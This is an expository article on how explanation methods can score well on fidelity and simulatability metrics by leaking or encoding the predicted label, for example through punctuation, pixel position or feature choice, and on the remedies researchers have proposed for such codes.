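# Label leakage and encoding in explanations optimized for fidelity scores

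## How explanations are scored, and how they can carry the answer

Machine-learning models usually make predictions through calculations too large for a person to follow. For a single prediction, an explanation method produces something short enough to inspect, which should show what the prediction was based on. Researchers often score these explanations by recovery, meaning how well a person or a second model can work out the prediction from the explanation. An explanation can score well by giving away the answer without conveying why the model reached it, a fault known as label leakage. In a closely related fault, encoding, the choice of which parts of the input to show carries information about the answer beyond the content of those parts.

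### Why recovery became the test

A model's input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or the entries in a patient's record. An explainer is the method or model that produces an explanation. One kind of explainer shows some of the features and hides the rest. The pattern of shown and hidden features for one input is called a mask, and an explainer that picks a mask for each input is called a selector. Many methods first give every feature an importance score, which is called feature attribution, and then keep the highest-scoring features. When the input is text, the selected words or passages are called an extractive rationale. The other kind of explainer writes a free-text rationale, which is new text such as "the reviewer praises the acting".

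Neither kind comes with a known correct answer to check it against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues noted in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate them. Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible does not help much either, because a sensible-looking explanation may have little to do with the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

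An explanation can be judged without relying on human taste by testing whether the model's prediction can be recovered from the features it shows. If those features carry the prediction, a model given only them should reach the same result, and a model without them should do worse. A fidelity score measures how far this holds.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and ROAR

Two widely used fidelity scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

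comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed. A low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the model is about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores.

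Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model predicts that it is positive with confidence 0.7. Removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency in the original form would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over several rationale lengths. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, scored 0.19 on comprehensiveness and 0.09 on sufficiency, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random highlighting.

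Both scores depend on feeding the model fragments unlike anything in its training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the oddness of the fragment rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with a constant. An image classifier trained on intact pictures fell to 0.5 per cent accuracy on the damaged ones. Classifiers trained afresh on damaged pictures still reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent for intact training and test images, so most of the first classifier's drop came from the unfamiliarity of the damaged pictures rather than from lost information.

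Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. The attribution method under test ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The experimenter replaces a set share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour value, trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues repeated this at shares from 10 to 90 per cent, training five classifiers at each share. A steeper fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. By this measure, the three basic attribution methods in their study, which belong to a popular family of tools, did no better than random choice of pixels.

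Retraining has a drawback, as they acknowledge, because the classifier that produces the score is no longer the model whose behaviour the attribution was meant to explain. Also, if several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### Simulatability

Tests that delete pixels or words are poorly suited to written explanations. Researchers instead score these, and many other explanations meant for human readers, by simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output with the help of its explanation. The observer, called the simulator, can be a person or another model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described the basic exercise, forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output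 is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as later experimenters ran it, the person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the input.

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, can be trivially easy if the explanation reveals that output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations do this, including LIME, which displays a predicted probability. They therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. They also measured baseline accuracy without explanations, and balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that nobody could succeed just by guessing the true label. In more than 2,100 responses from trained undergraduates, clear gains were rare. LIME improved accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage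 points, and explanations that compared an input with similar known cases improved accuracy on counterfactual prediction by about 10. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

Keeping the explained cases separate from the tested cases is harder when each explanation is a sentence about a single input. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the simulator, gave it the explanation of the same case it had to predict, and corrected the score for leakage. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues write in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that language models now commonly replace human simulators because studies with people are slow and expensive.

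### Explaining the model or explaining the label

Papers on these scores often mix two targets: the prediction of a particular model, right or wrong, and the true label in the data, such as the disease the patient really has. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the choice between them can change which features count as important. They trained a simple model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index. An attribution method that follows the model gave the index no credit. A method that follows correlations in the data gave it some, because the index is correlated with features the model did use.

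The choice between model-following and data-following attributions depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responded to. In a test on real loan data, the changes suggested by model-following attributions reduced predicted risk far more than those suggested by data-following ones. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response wants to learn about nature rather than one fitted model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, Chen and colleagues found that data-following attributions identified more of the causal genes.

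Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and simulatability are measured against the model's output, while ROAR measures accuracy on the true labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using any human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. An explanation can carry the answer under either target. A selector has no access to the true label of a new case, but it has the whole input, so it can predict the answer and pass that prediction on through the explanation.

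### How irrelevant features can predict a diagnosis

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example in which the task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from the common cold. An explainer takes the complete record as input, including symptoms and laboratory results. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour otherwise.

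Neither feature has any physiological bearing on the diagnosis, yet anyone who knows the pattern can predict pneumonia from the explanation as accurately as from the full record. Suppose the explanation reads "height: 180 cm". The probability of pneumonia is about average among people who are 180 cm tall, but high among people for whom the explainer chose to show that height. Puli and colleagues base their formal definition of encoding on the difference between these two probabilities. The useful information comes from the explainer's choice to show the height, but a score based only on recovery does not separate that choice from the value shown.

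The code raises the score only if the model that uses the explanation can decode it. A doctor who saw one such explanation would not understand it. But the predictor (the model that predicts the label from the shown features during the selector's training) is trained on thousands of examples and can learn that height means pneumonia. A classifier retrained on masked inputs, as in ROAR, can learn this too. With written explanations, the simulator may not need to learn a code, because it can already read the language the answer is written in.

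An explanation can carry the answer in three ways. One is position, as in the pneumonia example, where the signal is which slot in the record is visible, whatever the slot contains. In an image, an explanation could similarly show a pixel on the right for a dog and on the left for a cat. A text of twenty words has more than a million possible masks, and encoding a two-class label takes only two of them.

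An explanation can also carry the answer through the choice of values to show, when those values suggest the answer but were not the reason for it. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The explainer uses "not great" to determine that the review is negative, then shows "terrible" because that word on its own goes with bad reviews more often. A reader would find the highlight convincing, although "terrible" describes the reviewer's day and not the film.

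Free-text explanations can reveal the answer through their wording. For example, "The application was refused because it did not qualify" lets a simulator predict the outcome with certainty but gives no reason for it.

This last sentence is label leakage without encoding, because it doesn't involve selecting features. The pneumonia explanation is both leakage and encoding. Encoding can also occur in an explanation that is partly informative. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts survival. An explainer that shows only the relevant image shows real evidence, but its choice of image also reveals the hidden blood test result.

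Papers define leakage differently. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking whenever the simulator can recover the output from it without the input. By that measure, human-written explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset of commonsense questions and about 97 per cent in a dataset of sentence pairs. They do not regard this as a defect in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. The difficulty is telling a good reason apart from a bare restatement of the conclusion.

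### Leaks by accident and leaks by training

An explainer can leak the label even if it was not trained on a fidelity score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used standard attribution methods, none of them optimized for recovery, to compute masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images. A score can therefore reflect the shape of the mask when it was meant to measure the information in the pixels. The masks were not necessarily bad explanations, since a mask that traces the outline of a horse will naturally suggest a horse.

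They write the problem as an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the retrained classifier's accuracy. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third offsets the second, but it vanishes when the blanked pixels are easy to spot, because the mask can then be read off the image and adds no further information about the class. In ROAR, this kind of leak lowers the explainer's score. If the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, a sensible method marks the object, and the retrained classifier infers the class from the position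 of the blanked pixels. Accuracy stays high, so the method scores poorly.

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each hole with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels and skips the retraining. With flat filling, rankings of attribution methods had no correlation (−0.01) between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. With the blended filling and retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that processing attribution maps without using the model or the data could often raise their ROAR scores. They traced this to a bias towards blurry masks, and the same bias appeared in ROAD.

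Explanations can occasionally leak the label by accident, but training an explainer on the score rewards leakage. In the methods that Jethani and colleagues examined, the selector and the predictor are trained together. Training keeps each change that makes the label easier to recover, and typically also rewards showing fewer features. This favors a code for the label, which can take a single feature, over genuine evidence, which may take many. The code can emerge without anyone intending it, and the objective doesn't penalize it. Training can encourage leakage in the same way when a text-writing explainer is rewarded each time its simulator guesses correctly, because the most direct way to get a correct guess is to state the answer.

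### A high score is not faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they discuss a common technical guarantee that the highlight is a true record of the predictor's input, because the predictor receives only the highlighted words. They show that the highlight may still be useless to a reader who expects the words to be evidence, if the predictor responds to their position.

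Scores can rise even when the explanations stay the same. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether it has received a whole review or one of the fragments used for scoring, and adjusts the reported confidence accordingly. For one attribution method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews did not change. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Hsia and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

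The same question arises with natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026. One model, the writer, describes a target model's activation (its internal numerical state) in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The writer is rewarded according to how well the activation is rebuilt, so the description is used to recover an internal state instead of a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful rebuilding proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that under the standard training recipe the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported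 details.

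## Text selectors that signal the label with punctuation

The pneumonia code in the previous section was hypothetical, but researchers have found similar codes, sometimes a single punctuation mark, in trained text classifiers. These classifiers pick a few words from a review and predict its rating from those words alone.

### Training the selector and predictor together

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design behind most of these classifiers. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and a predictor outputs the label from those words alone. The training data contain no examples of good selections, so the selector learns only from the predictor's errors and from two penalties on the pattern of chosen words. Selectors for other kinds of data, such as L2X and INVASE, use a similar pairing.

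Let y be the correct rating and ŷ the rating predicted from the shown words. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector shows word t and 0 if it hides it. The cost of a mask is then:

cost = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error, and the second counts the shown words. The third counts the switches between hidden and shown words, which discourages scattered selections. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two penalties. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review incur a penalty of 5λ₁ + 2λ₂, while five isolated words incur 5λ₁ + 10λ₂.

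The selector outputs probabilities from which masks are sampled, and training minimizes the expected loss over these masks. For each text, training samples a few masks and makes the selector more likely to produce those with lower loss, while the predictor learns from the same samples.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, which rate aspects such as appearance and smell separately. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences concern which aspect. For appearance, 96 per cent of the selected words fell in sentences marked as being about it, compared with 81 per cent for a method based on attention weights. The design therefore does not always produce a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that predicting a numerical rating, as Lei and colleagues did, gives the selector richer feedback than predicting one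 of two classes, and so makes codes less likely.

### A comma for negative, a period for positive

The loss falls whenever the prediction improves, whatever the reason. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a code that exploits this, in which the selector shows a single comma if the review is negative and a single period if it is positive.

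Suppose that half the reviews are positive, that every review contains both marks, and that the selector can classify a full review correctly 90 per cent of the time in either class. Half of all reviews that contain a period are then positive, but 90 per cent of the reviews for which the selector shows a period are positive. The predictor only has to learn that a period means positive to be right 90 per cent of the time. A period in the middle of the text incurs a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂, while the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which is real evidence about a beer's appearance, incurs 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. Unless the phrase also gives better predictions, training favours the period.

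Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration. In their own example, the selector shows the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. They argue that, in theory, any cooperative selector that can predict the label accurately can degenerate in this way.

A selector can start signaling the label by accident. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an untrained selector that happens to show hyphens in negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate hyphens with negative reviews, so showing one in a negative review lowers the error, and training makes the selector show them more often. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell, but the standard method showed only a hyphen and still correctly predicted a negative rating. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that the predictor tends to learn faster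 than the selector, which gives it time to adapt to poor selections. Selections were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

Accuracy on the selected words does not reveal whether a selector is signalling the label with punctuation. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tested trained predictors on the full hotel reviews. The cleanliness predictor labelled every full review negative, and the service predictor recognized only 1 per cent of the positive reviews, although both did well on the selected words. Neither had been trained on full reviews, which could explain some of the failure. However, predictors trained with the paper's own remedy had not been trained on full reviews either, and most of them classified full reviews well.

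### Two kinds of opponent

A punctuation code leaves the real evidence among the hidden words. Yu and colleagues use this to detect it. They add a second predictor, called the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the hidden words. The selector then pays an extra penalty:

penalty = max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the gap required between them. Suppose h is 0.5. Under the comma code, the predictor's loss might be 0.1 and the complement predictor's 0.15, because the hidden words still include the complaint about stale cereal. The penalty is then 0.45. If the selector shows the complaint instead, the complement predictor can only guess. Its loss rises to about 0.69, the value for guessing between two equally common classes, and the penalty falls to zero.

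This penalty blocks codes that leave the evidence hidden. In one review of a murky beer, the standard method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", while Yu and colleagues' full method selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". But because the penalty concerns evidence left outside the selection, it cannot keep noise out of the selection, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2023. A selector might show the complaint together with a hyphen, and the predictor might still rely on the hyphen.

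Chang and colleagues make selectors compete instead. For the negative class, one selector picks text from negative reviews and a second picks text from positive ones. A third model, the discriminator, estimates which of the two produced a given selection. Training rewards the first selector when the discriminator is right and the second when the discriminator is wrong. Another set of three models does the same for the positive class.

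If the first selector shows commas, the rival can too, because positive reviews also contain commas. The discriminator cannot tell the selections apart, so the comma earns no reward. A word such as "stale" is harder to copy. Suppose it occurs in 10 per cent of negative reviews and 1 per cent of positive ones. The first selector can show it in up to 10 per cent of its reviews, but the rival in at most 1 per cent. Chang and colleagues prove that the rival's best strategy is to match the first selector's rate for each word as far as its own reviews allow.

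The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so it does not cover codes based on word order or combinations of words. The rival could still copy a simple position code, since every review has a first word. But the competition does not prevent a selector from leaking the label through a word that is common in one class but irrelevant to the rating, such as "terrible" in a remark about the reviewer's day, because the rival could not copy it.

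On beer reviews, Chang and colleagues' selector matched human-marked words better than the standard method for appearance and palate, but worse for smell. They measured the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of shown words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the selector showed). With 10 to 12 per cent of words shown, F1 rose from 56.2 with the standard method to 59.9 with theirs for appearance, and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for smell.

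### Training the stages separately

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. A classifier trains on full texts, and an attribution method uses it to give each word an importance score.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection, for example by keeping the highest-scoring words or the consecutive span with the highest total.
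3. A new classifier trains on the extracted words alone.

The final classifier's errors never reach the extractor, so the two cannot develop a code together, but a code could still come from the first stage. The first classifier has learned to predict the label from the whole text, and its importance scores may favour different words or positions in different classes. The final classifier can learn any such pattern. Rong and colleagues found this kind of leak in image masks that nobody had optimized for recovery, and Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH misses encoding when researchers use it as a score.

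Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the final classifier receives only the extracted words. The guarantee is valid, but it would also hold if the extracted text were only a comma.

One drawback of separate training is that nothing the final classifier learns can improve the selection, as Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) point out in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*. Their alternative, GenSPP, trains a new predictor for each of many fixed selectors, then creates new selectors by combining and altering the best ones. This addresses interlocking, where a selector and predictor get stuck because each has adapted to the other's poor choices. But it does not rule out a private code, because a new predictor can learn a consistent comma code from scratch, and GenSPP scores selectors partly on that predictor's accuracy.

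### Folded rationalization and the planted code

In the standard design, the selector and predictor each have their own encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The predictor's encoder processes only the selected words. If these are mostly hyphens, the encoder may learn little beyond recognizing hyphens.

Folded rationalization (FR) uses one encoder for both selecting words and predicting the label. The full review passes through the encoder, and a small selector layer picks out words. Only those words then pass through the same encoder, and a small predictor layer outputs the label. The encoder used for prediction must therefore also represent full reviews well enough for words to be selected from them.

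Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that this prevents the punctuation code. They call a word uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. Their theorem states that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same output for any two selections that contain only uninformative words. Selecting a comma would then lead to the same prediction as selecting a period.

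Liu and colleagues reason that adding an uninformative word to a review should not change the prediction, so the mask over the other words stays the same, and therefore so do the vectors of those words. Neither step follows in general, because different masks can give the same prediction and different vectors can give the same mask. They note that their analysis mainly concerns idealized models that fit the data perfectly. The theorem also does not cover a code that accompanies informative words.

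Their experiments provide better evidence. In one, they first trained the selector to encode the label by showing the first word of a review if the label was positive and hiding it if the label was negative. They stopped once this signal passed a chosen accuracy, then trained the selector together with a fresh predictor on the palate ratings. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary run.

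| Accuracy threshold for the planted code | Standard method: accuracy | Standard method: F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted code | 90.0 | 65.5 | 89.7 | 67.0 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

At the strongest setting, the standard method still predicted 87.6 per cent of ratings correctly, but its selections barely overlapped with the words people had marked. FR's selections matched those words much better, with an F1 of 51.0, although this was 16 points below its ordinary result. The test shows that the standard method may fail to recover from a code it starts with, but it did not measure how often such a code arises on its own.

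A second test introduced the fault in the predictor. The experimenters first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then began joint training on another aspect. For palate, after 20 rounds of this pretraining, the standard method had an F1 of 0.6 but an accuracy of 75.6 per cent, while FR had an F1 of 52.9 and an accuracy of 83.1 per cent.

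DAR, a method introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2023, first trains a classifier on full reviews and then freezes it. The selector must choose words from which both its partner and the frozen classifier can predict the label. The frozen classifier never learns from the selections, so it cannot learn a new code. It can still respond to a word like "terrible", which is associated with negative reviews even when it describes something other than what is being rated. In ordinary training, DAR reached an F1 of 66.6 for palate, compared with 58.0 for the best competing method.

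### Correlations that the data lack

Work on misleading correlations usually looks for them in the data. For example, reviewers who like a beer's smell often like its appearance too, so a model may use remarks about one to predict the other. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that a selector can create a correlation even if the data contain none. If T is an irrelevant pattern such as a period, then in the data:

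P(positive | T) = P(positive)

But the predictor sees only what a particular selector g has chosen, and there the probability can be higher:

P(positive | T, g) > P(positive)

One experiment showed how easily a predictor can fit poor selections. It used a selector trained to show about 10 per cent of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real evidence, though they were also unlike the text that classifier was trained on. The predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it looks more like overfitting than a working code for the label. Such overfitting is still enough to give the selector misleading feedback during training.

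The remedy adds an attacker that searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a period from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 prediction on the attacker's selections. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard method, but with the remedy it succeeded about half the time, which is close to chance.

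The remedy makes a code less rewarding but still possible. Suppose the selector shows a period from every positive review, with a target of 1, and the attacker shows one from every negative review, with a target of 0.5. The predictor's best output for a period is the average, 0.75, which still favours the positive class. A phrase found only in positive reviews can keep an output near 1, so the selector does better by showing real evidence where it exists. On beer reviews, F1 was higher than with the standard method in all nine comparisons, by up to 9.0 points. Adding the attacker to FR raised its F1 by up to 6.9 points. Each of these results comes from a single random seed.

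*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) questions the principle of maximum mutual information (MMI), which is to choose the words that reveal most about the label. It proposes instead to choose the parts of the input that the network can use, judged by the size of the vector they produce in its final layer. This removes the selector's direct reward for making the label easy to predict.

### Pretrained language models

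Many of these experiments used GRUs, an older and fairly small type of network. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that larger models can choose worse words. When they replaced a one-layer GRU with BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, the standard method's F1 for smell fell from 41.8 to 32.0. FR's fell from 50.2 to 39.5, so sharing an encoder did not prevent the decline.

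Yuan and colleagues also counted cases where the prediction was correct but the selection was nearly meaningless. A selection met this definition if it included at most 20 per cent of the human-marked words and at least 30 per cent of it was punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". The standard method with BERT failed in this way on 47.7 per cent of test reviews. Raising the second threshold to 50 per cent reduced the figure to 12.4 per cent. The stricter count is more convincing, because ordinary phrases also contain many function words.

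The PLMR paper attributes the problem to BERT's last layers, where the vectors for different words in a text become very similar, making evidence hard to distinguish from filler. PLMR uses BERT's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor. It removes irrelevant words in steps and uses the full text to guide the predictor during training. Its F1 for smell was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method using BERT. DAR, also using BERT, had an F1 of 72.8 on appearance ratings, compared with 20.5 for the standard method.

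Dai and Goebel (2026) still use joint training in *Learn from A Rationalist*, where a small selector and predictor learn to imitate a larger pair on film reviews and photographs. They describe the selected features as faithful because the model replaces all others with zeros before predicting. But the model adds position information after this step, so the predictor can still detect which features are missing. The smaller pair learns to match the larger pair's masks as well as its predictions, so it could inherit any code those masks contain.

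## A single pixel that predicts the digit, and the EVAL-X test

L2X and INVASE pair a selector with a predictor, like the text classifiers in the previous section, but they work on any kind of feature, including pixels and laboratory results. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy when the predictor received only one pixel of each image. They explained why training the two models jointly leads the selector to encode the label in its choice of features. They also proposed EVAL-X, a test for this encoding, and REAL-X, a training method based on the same idea.

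### What L2X and INVASE optimize

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X as a fast way to explain an existing classifier. Methods such as LIME run the classifier thousands of times to explain one input. L2X trains a single selector on many inputs, and afterwards each explanation takes one pass through that selector. The user sets k, the number of features to show. If S is the set of features that the selector picks for input X, and Y is the classifier's output, the aim is:

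maximize I(X_S; Y), with k features in S

The values of the shown features should reveal as much as possible about the classifier's output. Computing how much they reveal would require the probability of each output given every possible subset of features. L2X therefore trains a predictor to estimate these probabilities, and trains both networks to raise the probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's output. L2X replaces hidden features with zeros.

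Chen, Song and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the predictor's average log-probability for Y is a lower bound on the information the shown values carry about Y. The bound is exact only if the predictor outputs the true probability of Y given those values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes L2X and related methods in a common framework, states the same condition. But a predictor trained on the selector's masks learns the probability of Y given both the shown values and the selector's choice to show them, which makes it possible for the selector to encode Y in that choice.

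*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of shown features vary from one input to the next. It adds a third network, the baseline, which predicts from all the features and gives the selector a standard of comparison. The selector learns by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, and is penalized for each feature it shows.

L2X and INVASE share a joint objective. Let s be the mask that the selector draws for input x, m(x, s) the masked input, |s| the number of shown features, and q the probability that the predictor gives to the label y:

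maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ]

Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to raise this value. In L2X, the fixed k replaces the penalty λ|s|.

### A code for ten digits

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The top row is black in nearly all of them. Counting from the top left, the selector could show pixel 1 for a 0, pixel 2 for a 1, and so on up to pixel 10 for a 9. For an image of a 7, it would show pixel 8 and hide the other 783. If hidden pixels have a special value that no real pixel has, the predictor can detect which pixel is visible. It then needs only a table that maps each of the ten pixels to its digit.

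If the selector recognizes 97 per cent of the digits, the predictor is also right 97 per cent of the time. But the visible pixel is black whatever the digit, so someone who knew only that pixel 8 was black, and not why it was visible, would still put the chance of a 7 at about 10 per cent. The penalty per image is λ for the code and 50λ for showing 50 pixels along the pen stroke. If both give the same accuracy, the code has the better objective value for any positive λ.

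Jethani and colleagues found a code of this kind without planting one. They trained L2X with k set to 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200, then kept the smallest k whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of a model that saw the whole image. The full-image model reached 97.8 per cent accuracy, and L2X met the threshold with a single pixel. Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixel as a black background pixel. Choosing the smallest k favoured the most compact code here, although preferring the smallest sufficient explanation is reasonable when the shown features are evidence.

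L2X had done better in its original tests. Chen, Song and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 3s from 8s, and L2X selected four of the 49 square patches in each image. Given only those patches, the classifier agreed with its own full-image prediction 95.8 per cent of the time. The classifier was not trained alongside the selector, so it could not have learned a code in which the choice of patches signals the digit. In another test, people saw ten words from each film review and agreed with the classifier's rating 84.4 per cent of the time. The predictor used to train that selector averaged the vectors of the selected words, which discards their positions, so encoding the rating in word positions could not have helped the selector, though a misleading choice of words still could have.

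### Why one feature is enough

Lemma 1 in Jethani and colleagues' paper generalizes the digit code. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, a selector that shows at most one feature per input can achieve the best possible predictions.

The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector sees the whole input, so it can infer the class and show the assigned feature, which the predictor maps to that class with probability 1. The log-probability is then 0, its highest possible value, so showing more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The selector can even show no features for one of the classes, because the predictor can identify that class from the empty mask.

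If there are more classes than features, the code needs slightly larger masks. Ten features allow 10 one-feature masks and 45 two-feature masks, enough for 50 classes. If the input only makes some labels more likely than others, the selector can encode an approximate probability. With 784 pixels and ten digits, it could reserve 78 pixels for each digit, with each pixel representing a different level of confidence.

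Explainers that do not hide features can also encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues mention a network that outputs a separate linear model to explain each input. Such a network could put its prediction in the constant term and set every other coefficient to zero.

### Why control-flow features disappear

Lemma 2 concerns control-flow features, which determine what other features matter. Chen, Song and colleagues call them switch features. One is the blood test in the chest-pain example, which measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The heart scan matters more if the result is abnormal, and the chest X-ray matters more if it is normal.

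The lemma treats such data as a decision tree. Control-flow features determine which branch an input follows, and each branch ends in its own set of features that determine the label's probability. The lemma states that a selector that optimizes the joint objective omits features used only to choose the branch.

For a patient with abnormal troponin, showing both the troponin blood test and the heart scan incurs a penalty of 2λ, while showing the scan alone incurs λ. The predictor does equally well either way, because the selector shows the scan only when troponin is abnormal, so a visible scan already reveals the blood test result. The selector therefore hides the blood test to reduce the penalty.

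Chen, Song and colleagues had tested L2X on artificial data with a switch feature, but their measure could easily have missed this fault. Each input had five relevant features, the switch and four others, and they measured the median rank L2X gave these five. If L2X ranked the four others first and the switch tenth, the ranks would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a median of 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

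*Hide&Seek* (2026) proves a related result. In a broad class of problems, some selector and predictor can exploit the mask to get a lower training loss than the intended pair.

### Why retraining learns the code

Jethani and colleagues point out that a new classifier can learn the code from the masked data, even though it played no part in developing the code. Under the digit code, each masked training image shows one pixel and comes with its label. About 97 per cent of the images that show pixel 8 are labelled 7, so any competent classifier will learn that pixel 8 means 7. Starting from fresh random weights doesn't make the classifier a fair judge, because the pattern is still in the data.

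In symbols, let v be the set of shown features and a their values. The judge should use the first of these probabilities, but retraining teaches it the second:

P(y | x_v = a)

P(y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v)

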